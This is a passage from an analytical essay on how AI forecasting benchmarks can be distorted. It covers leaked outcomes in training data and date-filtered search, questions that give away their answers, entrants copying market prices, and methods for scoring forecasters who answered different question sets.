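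OpenAI gives October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues asked this model when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which did not become public until 8 November. The model may have learned the date from text published after its stated cutoff, but it could also have guessed the day, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

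Some researchers have tried telling models to ignore what they know. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff and the rest after every cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score.

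The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, they scored about the same (0.23 and 0.21).

Reading a model's reasoning does not expose the problem. With the instruction in place, about 98% of the models' written explanations did not mention later events, yet the advantage on older questions remained. Models trained to reason at length mentioned later events least often but had the largest advantage on older questions.

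Paleka and colleagues suggest using a model's release date as a stricter limit, since a company cannot train a model on events after its release. This fails only if the company later adds facts to the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Anthropic reportedly did so for its Claude app, whose instructions mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

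The release-date rule also removes much of the speed that makes backtests attractive, because nobody can test a new model until enough events have resolved after its release. Wang and colleagues did not follow the rule in FABench and relied on the models' stated cutoffs instead, because most of the models came out after 1 July 2026. Without search, the best of these models scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, so they probably did not recall many outcomes.

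Another option is to test a model trained only on text from before a fixed date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of how models interpret central-bank statements, compares such models with modern ones and finds that the modern ones recall outcomes that appear only in later text. But the date-limited models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a leading model forecasts.

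### Why a before-and-after check fails

One way to test for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) did this with 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The Claude models' Brier scores on the two groups differed by about 0.03 or less, and were slightly worse on the older questions. The study treated every question resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as unseen, but three of its four Claude models have later cutoffs, one in January 2026. Some of these answers may therefore have been in the training data.

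Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can mislead even when the dates are right. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four of the five did significantly better on earlier questions than on later ones, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score after allowing for the crowd's forecast. A model's background knowledge is freshest near its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse with time even if nothing leaks. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage. A model that does equally well before and after its cutoff may therefore still be benefiting from leaked answers.

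To measure the effect of leakage, researchers trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), except for one difference. The training text included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, which stated the outcomes for the first copy but had them removed for the second. The first copy's Brier score was better than the second's by about 0.01 with one document per question, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64.

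Faint traces of an answer do a lot of the damage. Suppose a model's honest forecast has a squared error of $b$, and leaked information moves it a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome. The remaining error is $(1-w)^2 b$, so the leak saves

$$b\,w(2-w).$$

If the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened, the squared error $b$ is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 70%, cuts the error to 0.09. That is three quarters of the reduction that would come from knowing the answer. The reduction is also largest where the honest forecast was most wrong. In the experiment, it was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. A backtest therefore overstates a model's skill most on surprising events, where good forecasters would otherwise stand out.

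Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate the inflation and add it back to the score. The first is to look for a sudden worsening at the cutoff. Forecasting skill should fade gradually with time, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden drop there is a sign of leakage. The second is to measure how much the tested model's score changes over the period and subtract the change for a similar model that cannot have seen any of the answers. If the tested model does 0.05 worse on the later questions and the comparison model does 0.04 worse, the estimated leakage is 0.01.

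Only GPT-5.5 showed a clear drop at its cutoff. Its advantage over earlier OpenAI models fell by 0.078 in December 2025, but only 60 questions came before the drop. The drop probably also overstates the inflation per question, since the same method gave about twice the true figure in the planted experiment. The other models showed no significant leakage, but for most of them the tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.11. A backtest could therefore contain enough undetected leakage to hide a lead of 0.02, which was the superforecasters' margin over the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025.

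### Answers in the questions

A system that has never read about an event can infer the outcome from the question itself. Suppose a test run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no.

The same logic can also reveal that an answer is yes. A widely used 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and co-authors includes only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and one asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. That question could not have resolved as no by January 2024, so the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of this dataset, and at least 10% of a 2025 dataset called PROPHET, could be answered this way without any forecasting. Organisers can fix this by including a question only if they could have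 confirmed its answer by the test date, whatever that answer turned out to be, but they then lose most questions with distant deadlines.

Questions written from news articles after the event can also hint at their answers, because the articles mostly report things that happened. Daily Oracle, a dataset generated from news, asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Probably nobody would have asked this in October. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. Weak classifiers answered over 80% of its yes/no questions correctly by exploiting patterns in the questions.

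Writing questions from news articles also leaves out some reasonable questions. If a company closes early in 2025, few journalists will write about its third-quarter revenue, so a dataset built from their articles is unlikely to include a question about it. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

Sometimes a question's wording contains the answer. Wang and colleagues report that this was true of more than 40% of the questions in another news-based dataset, OpenForesight, before its developers edited them. For some FABench questions, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent pick scheduled announcements from calendars published before the forecast date, and set each threshold by a fixed rule. They acknowledge that the agents writing some of the other questions could see the outcomes.

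### Answers in the search results

A forecaster needs recent news, so most backtests let the system search the web with a filter that excludes pages dated after the forecast. The filter relies on page dates, which are often wrong or outdated.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found several ways for answers to get past search engines' date filters. One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. They also included a 2016 article whose text didn't give away the answer, but which now had a box of related stories mentioning a launch in December 2023. On another question, a page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page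 can also reveal an answer by what it omits. For example, a timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war answers a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

The researchers tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 Metaculus questions and had a language model judge about 100 pages for each. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran a smaller test of three search services that developers use in bots. They recorded search results for 150 prediction-market questions still open in September 2026, then repeated some of the searches after the questions settled. The studies judged leaks by slightly different standards, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

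| Search tool, with its date filter | Questions | Results gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 393 | 41% |
| DuckDuckGo | 389 | 55% |
| Serper (Google's results) | 60 | 43% |
| Tavily | 60 | 60% |
| Exa | 60 | 92% |

El Lahib and colleagues then gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, no better than without search, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages. They had picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

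The effect on the settled prediction-market questions was also large. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with the results recorded live, 0.137 with Tavily's filtered results and 0.080 with Exa's. Market prices scored 0.176 on the full set of questions, so leakage would have made a model that trails the market appear to beat it easily. The repeat searches took place within about two months of the events, so choosing recent questions does not prevent leakage. It does reduce it, because pages have had less time to change. In the Google audit, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

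Search rankings can leak information even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and pages about US politics ranked high, although the date had no special political meaning until the Capitol riot in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. The search engine ranks old pages by what matters today, so checking the pages one by one cannot reveal the leak.

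### Archives and filters

The most direct defence is to save the pages before the event. FABench's archive holds about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all captured before 1 July 2026, and its ranking formula uses no later data. Eight models improved about four fifths as much with the archive alone as with the archive and the live web together. The archive helped less on questions about technology, health and culture, where the decisive page is often on a company's or regulator's site.

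Some archives are less strict. BTF-2, a backtest from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, freezes its pages but ranks them with a live Google search, so later events can still influence which pages a system reads first. Its developers acknowledge this. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects to frozen snapshots in general because they prevent a system from searching the web as it would in real use.

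Scores also depend on which search service collected the pages. When Tao and colleagues gave the same model evidence from four search services, all recorded live, its Brier score varied by up to 0.043, while the four models they compared on identical evidence differed by only 0.027. No archive can remove answers from a model's training data, so each set of questions expires once developers train new models on later text.

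Another way to limit leaks is to search the live web and filter the results. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) used the search engine's date filter, had a language model remove pages with later information, cut off data series at the forecast date, and blocked the web pages that would resolve the questions. A different model audited the results and flagged only 1.5% of those that had passed. But the system read many results per question, so 18% of the questions on which it used web search had at least one flagged result. The filter also discarded 30% of the results that the auditor considered clean (577 results). No person checked either model's judgements.

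Murphy's cutoff for data series does not deal with revisions. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, for example, and many databases now hold only the new figures. A backtest set in 2000 that uses one of these databases would show a forecaster numbers that nobody had at the time. Filtering out pages that now reveal the outcome can also distort the evidence. Such a page may originally have contained reports suggesting a different outcome, and removing it spares the system a misleading source that a real forecaster would have read.

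A filter that is given the answer can cause similar problems. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter in Agentic Time Machine blocked a legitimate forecast of award nominations because the forecast matched the outcome, even though it was published two days before the announcement. FABench's reviewing model is given neither the question nor the answer. It withholds any page that contains later information or whose timing is unclear, which came to 16% of about 300,000 pages. All eight models did slightly better with this filtered search than with the archive. The difference may come from useful extra pages or a small remaining leak, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

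### Simulated worlds

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasting entirely in simulation. The benchmark, which the Forecasting Research Institute released in November 2026, uses an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, the strategy game FreeCiv, and a model of how diseases spread.

The organiser runs a simulated world to a chosen moment and saves its exact state privately. Models receive a written report on the world's history and current condition, followed by questions such as whether a disaster will strike a city within five game years. The organiser then restarts the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If the disaster occurs in 50 of the replays, its probability is about 5%.

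Scores are available the same day, and the outcomes appear in no news article. The organiser can also remove most of the luck from the result by scoring a forecast against the probability itself, which WOMAC has to estimate from other entrants' forecasts.

Simulation makes it practical to test forecasts of rare events. The city simulator provided 940 questions about events with an average probability of 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated these probabilities, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. A real-world test would need about 670 such questions for ten of the events to happen.

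Fresh worlds do not remove every advantage. All three simulators are public and probably appear in the models' training data, so a model may know their rules. A developer could train on worlds from the same simulators, and a system that can run code could simulate the reported situation. The organiser could hide or change some of the rules, but Lee and colleagues say this would reduce the risk of gaming without removing it.

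The reports also leave out part of each saved state, so even a perfect forecaster could not always match the replay probabilities. In the disease simulator, the missing information explains little of the models' error, because a standard epidemic formula using only the report beat 17 of the 24 models.

It is less clear that skill in simulated worlds carries over to real ones. Model rankings agreed closely with FutureEval's (a correlation of 0.90) but only weakly with ForecastBench's (0.37). General ability may explain much of the agreement, since none of the remaining correlations was clearly different from zero once the researchers adjusted for it. There is some evidence that the simulations reveal real weaknesses. The models set the upper end of their ranges too low both in long-range FreeCiv forecasts and with historical US measles data. The study tested no human forecasters, so it cannot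 show whether people would do better.

### What live questions leave open

Live questions are still the best protection, because a model cannot remember or look up an outcome that does not exist yet. But an organiser has to check that events have not already settled the question. In September 2026, some of the search results recorded for open questions already gave the result, such as a film's review score that had passed the threshold. A live test also does not stop a system from reading the crowd's forecast.

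It also doesn't stop developers from preparing for predictable questions. ForecastBench's dataset questions follow a few published templates, and most ask whether a number will rise by a certain date. Murphy built a baseline that uses no language model and forecasts each question using the historical frequency for its source and type. On 200 dataset questions, it scored 58.3 on the Brier Index. An earlier version of Cassi's system scored 59.6, not significantly better, and Murphy's own system scored 62.7.

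Knowing these frequencies is a forecasting skill, but a narrow one, and a high score on the templates may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Murphy found that adding the frequencies to his system made almost no difference, since the system already found better data by searching. Tuning to templates may therefore help weak systems more than strong ones.

Timing can also give one entrant an advantage. Suppose a share index moves by about 1% a day and stands 2% above the threshold in a question. With 16 days left, the right forecast is about 69%, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. With the same lead and one day left, the right forecast is about 98%, with an expected score of 0.02. Two equally skilled forecasters would have very different expected scores if one could answer 15 days after the other.

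The news available to entrants also changes quickly. When Tao and colleagues repeated their live searches after two days, 71% of the pages were new. The models' Brier scores nonetheless stayed roughly flat as the events approached, perhaps because the searches often missed the decisive information. Market prices were more accurate than the models throughout. Other entrants might still benefit from forecasting later, so the safest rule is to collect all forecasts on a question at about the same time, as FutureEval does with its bots and Pros.

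## How can a test tell forecasting from copying the crowd?

Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round come from platforms that publish a crowd forecast, and the benchmark includes that forecast, usually a market price, in the prompt. A system can score well on these questions by copying it. Leaving the forecast out of the prompt does not prevent this, because a system can find it by searching the web, or its training data may include it.

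Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. Comparing a model with that crowd is circular if the model got its answer from the crowd. Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because one may have had access to more of the crowd's forecasts than another.

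### What the price is worth to a model

Good Judgment, citing the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

A forecaster's probabilities can correlate strongly with market prices without being copied from them. Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, and found that half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. A competent forecaster who had never seen the prices would also give most of those events a very low or very high probability, and so would correlate strongly with the market.

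A better test gives the same model the same questions with and without the price, as the Institute does with its own baseline models. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs. The price improved the score in 29 of the 30, by a median of 15.7 points on the Brier Index. Without it, the models scored 51.5, little better than the 50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

These models had simple prompts and no news, so the price was their only recent information. It would help a system that can search the web less. Li and colleagues also found that models have little information about market questions without prices or search. Under those conditions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 on their Polymarket questions. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of yes answers, would have scored about 0.216.

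Access to the crowd forecast can also change how AI compares with people. In ForecastBench's original results, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov summarise them, the best model had a Brier score of 0.136 without the crowd forecast and 0.122 with it. The general public scored 0.121, so the model nearly matched the public only when it had the crowd forecast.

### The copier's score

Dominus proposes comparing every entrant with a copier, who submits the price unchanged. On 11 August 2026, a copier would have scored 70.9 on ForecastBench's market questions.

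The price in the prompt is ten days old when forecasts are due, so a system can copy the crowd by submitting either that price or a newer one. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the price on the due date had 0.077. A system that looked up and submitted the newer price would have scored 72.3, which is 1.3 points better than copying the prompt and takes no more forecasting skill.

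| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copier of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copier of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by repeating the price than by adjusting it. If their adjustments were pure noise, a rough calculation from the two scores gives a typical adjustment of about 13 percentage points. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecaster that copied the price in the prompt.

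### Edge over the price

An entrant's edge over the price on a question is the price's Brier score minus the entrant's. If $b$ is the price, $p$ the forecast and $x$ the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), then

$$\text{edge} = (b-x)^2 - (p-x)^2.$$

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the average edge the Alpha Score. A positive edge means the entrant beat the price, and a copier's edge is exactly zero on every question. The table shows the edge from several forecasts when the price is 60%.

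| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average, for someone who believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (copying) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| 80% | +0.12 | −0.28 | +0.04 |
| 90% | +0.15 | −0.45 | +0.03 |

The honest report of 80% earns the most on average because subtracting the price's score, which the entrant cannot change, leaves the Brier score's incentives intact. Unlike Hanson's market rule, this score gives no reward for forecasting first, because the organiser compares everyone with the same price.

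If the true probability is $q$, the expected edge is $(b-q)^2 - (p-q)^2$. An entrant who disagrees with the price gains on average only if their forecast is closer to $q$ than the price is. In the example, the 80% forecast has a positive expected edge if the true probability is above 70%, the midpoint between the price and the forecast, and a negative one if it is below.

A small positive edge can still come from something other than forecasting skill. A system will have an edge if it fetches a newer price than the organiser's benchmark price. Political prices tend to be too close to 50%, so a system that moves all of them further from 50% will have an edge too.

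### Testing 527 entries against the market

Dominus calculated the average edge of each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, then resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average depended on luck. With so many tests, some entries will appear to beat the market by chance, so Dominus applied a standard correction that keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

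Before the correction, only two entries beat the market at the usual 5% significance level. Cassi's system had an edge of 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median had one of 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus estimates that about two entries would beat the market at that level by luck alone.

Dominus nonetheless argues that these two results should be read without correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Institute recruited as its human benchmark in 2024, before it had any of their scores. It is less convincing for Cassi. The Institute singled out Cassi's system because it topped the same leaderboard, so its high score is part of why anyone tested it.

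Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price entrants saw, but the calculation uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which subtract the error of the price on the due date. The due-date price is harder to beat. An entrant who copied the price they saw would score about 0.008 worse than it on average, so some of the 442 "worse" entries may have been exact copies. By the same reasoning, the superforecasters probably beat the price they saw by more than 0.017. The analysis is good evidence that most AI entries added nothing to the market price, but weaker evidence that this is true of all of them.

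### What a resemblance to the price can't show

Two anonymous systems among the top 30 entries gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price in 67% and 58% of cases, and several others did so in 41% to 47%. Outside developers do not publish their prompts, so nobody can tell from these figures whether a system read the price, looked up a newer one, or reached a similar number independently. Accidental matches are common on near-certain questions, where two independent forecasters can easily both say 1%.

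Dominus acknowledges this and makes claims only about resemblance, not about how entrants work. The paired runs do show that the price changed the answers, but they cover only the Institute's own models. No outside entry has a version without the price for comparison.

The superforecasters also saw a market price for each of the 90 market questions in their set, and some openly used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving towards a crowd that was more confident than they were. So access to the price does not by itself make ForecastBench's comparison unfair to the humans. But a score of 76 reflects the crowd's forecasting as well as the entrant's, whether the entrant is a person or a machine.

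### Interest rates and the Financial Times test

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes the test as a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls on what the model could know. The AI matched the market, and the newspaper concluded that the AI did not yet have "the judgment to see where the market errs".

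The system's explanations suggest why the two were so close. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities, as its starting points. Models' explanations do not reliably show how they reach their answers, but these at least show that the system had the prices and treated them as relevant.

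Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper's own journalist, Joel Suss, as writing earlier, in 2025, that superforecasters were ahead of the market that year, as in 2023 and 2024. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* puts their average advantage over futures at 30% in 2024–2025. Good Judgment sells these forecasts and chose which findings to quote.

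Its main example is weaker evidence than it sounds. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. If the market stood at 92%, the superforecasters' edge on that meeting was 0.006. If the Fed had not cut, it would have been −0.15. A forecast of 100% beats a price of 92% on average only if the true probability of a cut is above 96%, and one meeting cannot show whether it was. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the backtest covers only about 14 decisions.

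Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist the market's overreactions. It cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures swung sharply against further rate rises and superforecasters, correctly, barely changed their forecasts. The objection applies to a system that copies the market price, but one that starts from the price and adjusts it could also resist overreactions if its adjustments are good.

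### The case for using the price

A forecaster with a real decision to make would be foolish to ignore a market price. Good forecasters look for the price, ask what the traders might have missed, and often use it unchanged as their forecast. On this view, a test that hides the price measures an artificial skill, and a system that relies on the crowd when it should is forecasting well.

Paleka and colleagues partly agree. They note that human forecasters on these platforms can also see the crowd's forecast, but have a reason to beat it. They propose that ambitious benchmarks openly give the model the market price and measure its edge over that price.

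Edge still fails to identify one kind of useful forecaster. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the price is 60% and a system forecasts 85%. The system's expected edge is negative because its forecast is further from the truth than the price. But the average of the two is 72.5%, which is closer to the truth than either. Averaging helps here because the price is too low and the forecast is too high. If the system had forecast 55%, the average would have been 57.5%, which is worse than the price alone.

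In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, the system did slightly worse than the market price on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, but a combination of the two beat the price alone. A pure copier could not produce that result, since averaging the price with itself changes nothing. Part of the gain could come from correcting a general bias in prices instead of from knowledge of particular events, but the system was evidently doing more than repeating the crowd.

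Organisers could check whether an entry beats the market price and whether combining the two gives a better forecast than the price alone. They would need to fix the combination weights in advance, because weights chosen after the outcomes are known can make almost any forecaster look helpful.

### Remedies

Because FutureEval hides the human forecasts, copying the Pros cannot explain the near-tie that Wilson reported for summer 2026. But bots and Pros can both still read a prediction market on the same event. The contest therefore compares how well the two sides use public information, including other people's forecasts.

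Short answer windows give a crowd little time to form on a new question, but if a market on the same event has been open for months, a program can fetch its price in seconds. The more dependable benefit is that everyone answers at about the same time, so the organiser can compare all the forecasts with the same fresh price. With ForecastBench's ten-day gap, a system can gain by looking up a newer price.

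Entrants can also seal their forecasts. In Foresight Arena, the benchmark that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose, each entrant combines their forecasts with a random secret and publishes only a hash of the result before the deadline. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a message and that nobody can feasibly turn back into the message. After the deadline, each entrant reveals their forecasts and secret, and software checks that these produce the same hash. Without the secret, a rival could find the forecast on a single question by hashing all 10,001 possibilities, since forecasts are whole numbers from 0 to 10,000.

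A commit-reveal scheme stops entrants from copying one another and stops anyone, including the organiser, from changing a forecast later. It does not hide the market price, so Foresight Arena also records Polymarket's price at the deadline and scores entrants on their edge over it. The scheme also needs a penalty for entrants who never reveal their forecasts, or they could drop those that the news has turned against. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's published results come from a simulation, so they do not show how real systems would perform.

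If a question has never appeared on any platform, a system can't copy its price, but it can often use the price of a related question. For example, a system answering a new question about the Fed could still consult interest-rate futures. Original questions work better on subjects that nobody trades, and best in simulated worlds, where no crowd exists. However, the organiser loses the market price as a benchmark and has to pay skilled people to provide another one.

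Publishing the copier's score is the easiest remedy, because ForecastBench already has the data. Dominus suggests drawing it as a line on the leaderboard. Two lines would be better, one for copying the price in the prompt and one for copying the price on the due date, both recalculated as the set of resolved questions changes. Readers could then see how much an entrant added to the crowd's forecast without anyone having to prove how the entrant works. To learn more about an entrant's method, the organiser could ask outside developers to enter each system twice, with and without access to prices, as the Institute does with its own models.

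## How can scores on different questions be compared, and how many questions are enough?

The fairest way to compare entrants is to give them all the same questions at the same time. Organisers often can't do this, because bots miss questions, new models are released after old questions have closed, and ForecastBench's superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024. They then have to compare scores from different sets of questions.

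The table shows two forecasters who each answered three of four questions, along with the market price. Each probability is the one given to the outcome that occurred, with its Brier score in brackets.

| Question | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 90% (0.01) | – | 80% (0.04) |
| 2 (easy) | 80% (0.04) | 90% (0.01) | 80% (0.04) |
| 3 (hard) | 40% (0.36) | 50% (0.25) | 40% (0.36) |
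| 4 (hard) | – | 50% (0.25) | 40% (0.36) |
| Average | 0.137 | 0.170 | 0.200 |

Lower scores are better, and B scored lower than A on both questions they shared. A has the lower average only because A skipped a hard question and B skipped an easy one.

In a test of seven AI models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to differences between questions and 0.5% to differences between models. A slightly easier set of questions can therefore outweigh differences in skill. On sites where people choose their own questions, they can improve their raw average just by picking easy ones, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out.

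### Scoring against the other entrants

The head-to-head score uses only the questions both forecasters answered, so questions 1 and 4 don't count. B's score against A is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's. It is 11.8 on question 2 and 22.3 on question 3, an average of 17. This is the cleanest comparison available, but it needs enough shared questions.

The peer score extends the idea to a whole field. With $n$ entrants, entrant $i$ receives

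$$100\left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \ln p_j\right),$$

which is the average of their head-to-head scores against everyone else. If three entrants gave 80%, 60% and 40% to the outcome, their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. A hard question lowers everybody's log score, so subtracting the others' average removes most of its effect.

However, a peer score depends on who else answered. If the entrant at 40% had instead said 80%, the first entrant's score would fall from +49 to +14 for the same forecast. On Metaculus' main site, the community prediction (a median that gives recent forecasts more weight) has an average peer score of 14.8. The winning bot of spring 2026 averaged 18.9 against other bots, which doesn't show that it forecasts better than the community. Metaculus warns against comparing the two numbers directly.

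The IARPA-funded Hybrid Forecasting Competition, described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), rescaled each day's Brier scores on each question to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling by day also adjusts for questions getting easier as their deadlines approach. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) adjusts for timing by subtracting the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts from each forecast's score.

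Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences on easy questions, a problem that subtraction alone avoids. When all the forecasters say 98% or 99% about something that then happens, their scores barely differ, and dividing by that spread makes a trivial gap count as much as a large gap on a hard question.

### Estimating how hard each question was

The Forecasting Research Institute ranked ForecastBench entrants by raw Brier scores at first, when everybody had answered the same questions. It now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. In the form that Murphy gives, an entrant's adjusted score on a question is

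$$\text{adjusted} = \text{Brier} - d + \bar{d},$$

where $d$ is the question's difficulty and $\bar{d}$ is the average difficulty in a reference set of questions. Adding $\bar{d}$ is only for presentation, as it puts the result back on the scale of an ordinary Brier score.

On the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price. In the example, A beat the market by 0.01 on average and B beat it by 0.083. The average difficulty of the four questions is 0.20, so their adjusted scores are 0.19 and 0.117, and B is correctly ahead.

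Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from the forecasts. It assumes that each Brier score is the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some noise, and finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. Here A scored worse than B by 0.03 and 0.11 on the two questions they share, so the fit rates A 0.07 worse overall. Questions 1 and 4 don't affect this comparison, but they would if a third forecaster had also answered them.

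The Institute uses other forecasters to compare systems with people who never answered the same questions. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and answered none of the questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, so the Institute compares them through models that answered both sets. The errors in each link add up, which is one reason the Institute says that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

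The difficulty estimates may also be biased, because an old model tends to forecast worse as its knowledge goes out of date. If the fit treats the model's skill as constant, later questions will look harder than they are, and newer systems will get too much credit for answering them. The Institute drops models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoffs, which should reduce this bias but not remove it.

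The Institute tested its method in simulations where the true ranking of forecasters was known. According to Dominus's summary of its ranking-methodology paper, the rankings from difficulty-adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.81 for peer scores, 0.78 for a version of the skill score that measures improvement over a reference forecast, and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Some simulations deliberately used questions on which the market price was a poor guide to how hard forecasters found them. These results are good evidence that raw scores need some correction and that the Institute's correction is sensible, though the Institute was testing its own method.

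The market price is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Dominus grouped the 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts by how close the price was to 50% and found that the average entrant did best, relative to the market, when the price was closest to 50%. Scores relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the closest and farthest groups, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. An entrant who happened to get more questions priced near 50% would therefore look better than they are.

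This matters much less for strong forecasters. Among the 90 entries that matched or beat the market, the difference was 0.013. When Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to match the mix that everyone else answered, their average lead over the price changed from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

### What happens when an entrant skips a question

Organisers have to decide how to score missing forecasts, because without a penalty entrants could answer only the questions they liked. ForecastBench counts a missing forecast as 50% and requires models to answer at least 95% of the questions. A forecast of 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25, and nobody who reports honestly expects to do worse than that, so skipping can't improve an entrant's expected score. The penalty varies by question. Compared with forecasting the market price, skipping a question priced at 97% adds about 0.25 to the score for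 that question if the event happens, while skipping one priced at 50% adds nothing. An entrant who missed a random 5% of market questions would add about 0.009 to their average score, which is half the superforecasters' lead over the market price.

Metaculus ranks bots by total peer score and counts a missed question as zero. In spring 2026, Preseen-Chestnut and Preseen-Atlas had almost the same average, 18.26 and 18.25. Judging from their totals, Chestnut was scored on about 228 questions and finished fifth, while Atlas was scored on about 290 and finished second. But an entrant who expects to do worse than the field on a question gains by leaving it blank, because zero is better than a negative score.

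The Hybrid Forecasting Competition gave forecasters the median score of the others for each day before their first forecast on a question. This helps people who join late, but it rewards weak forecasters for waiting. ForecastBench's rule penalizes accidents more heavily, such as a news service failing for a day, but it is harder to exploit strategically.

### How a score fell without any forecast changing

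Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index that ForecastBench has used since March 2026:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}}\right).$$

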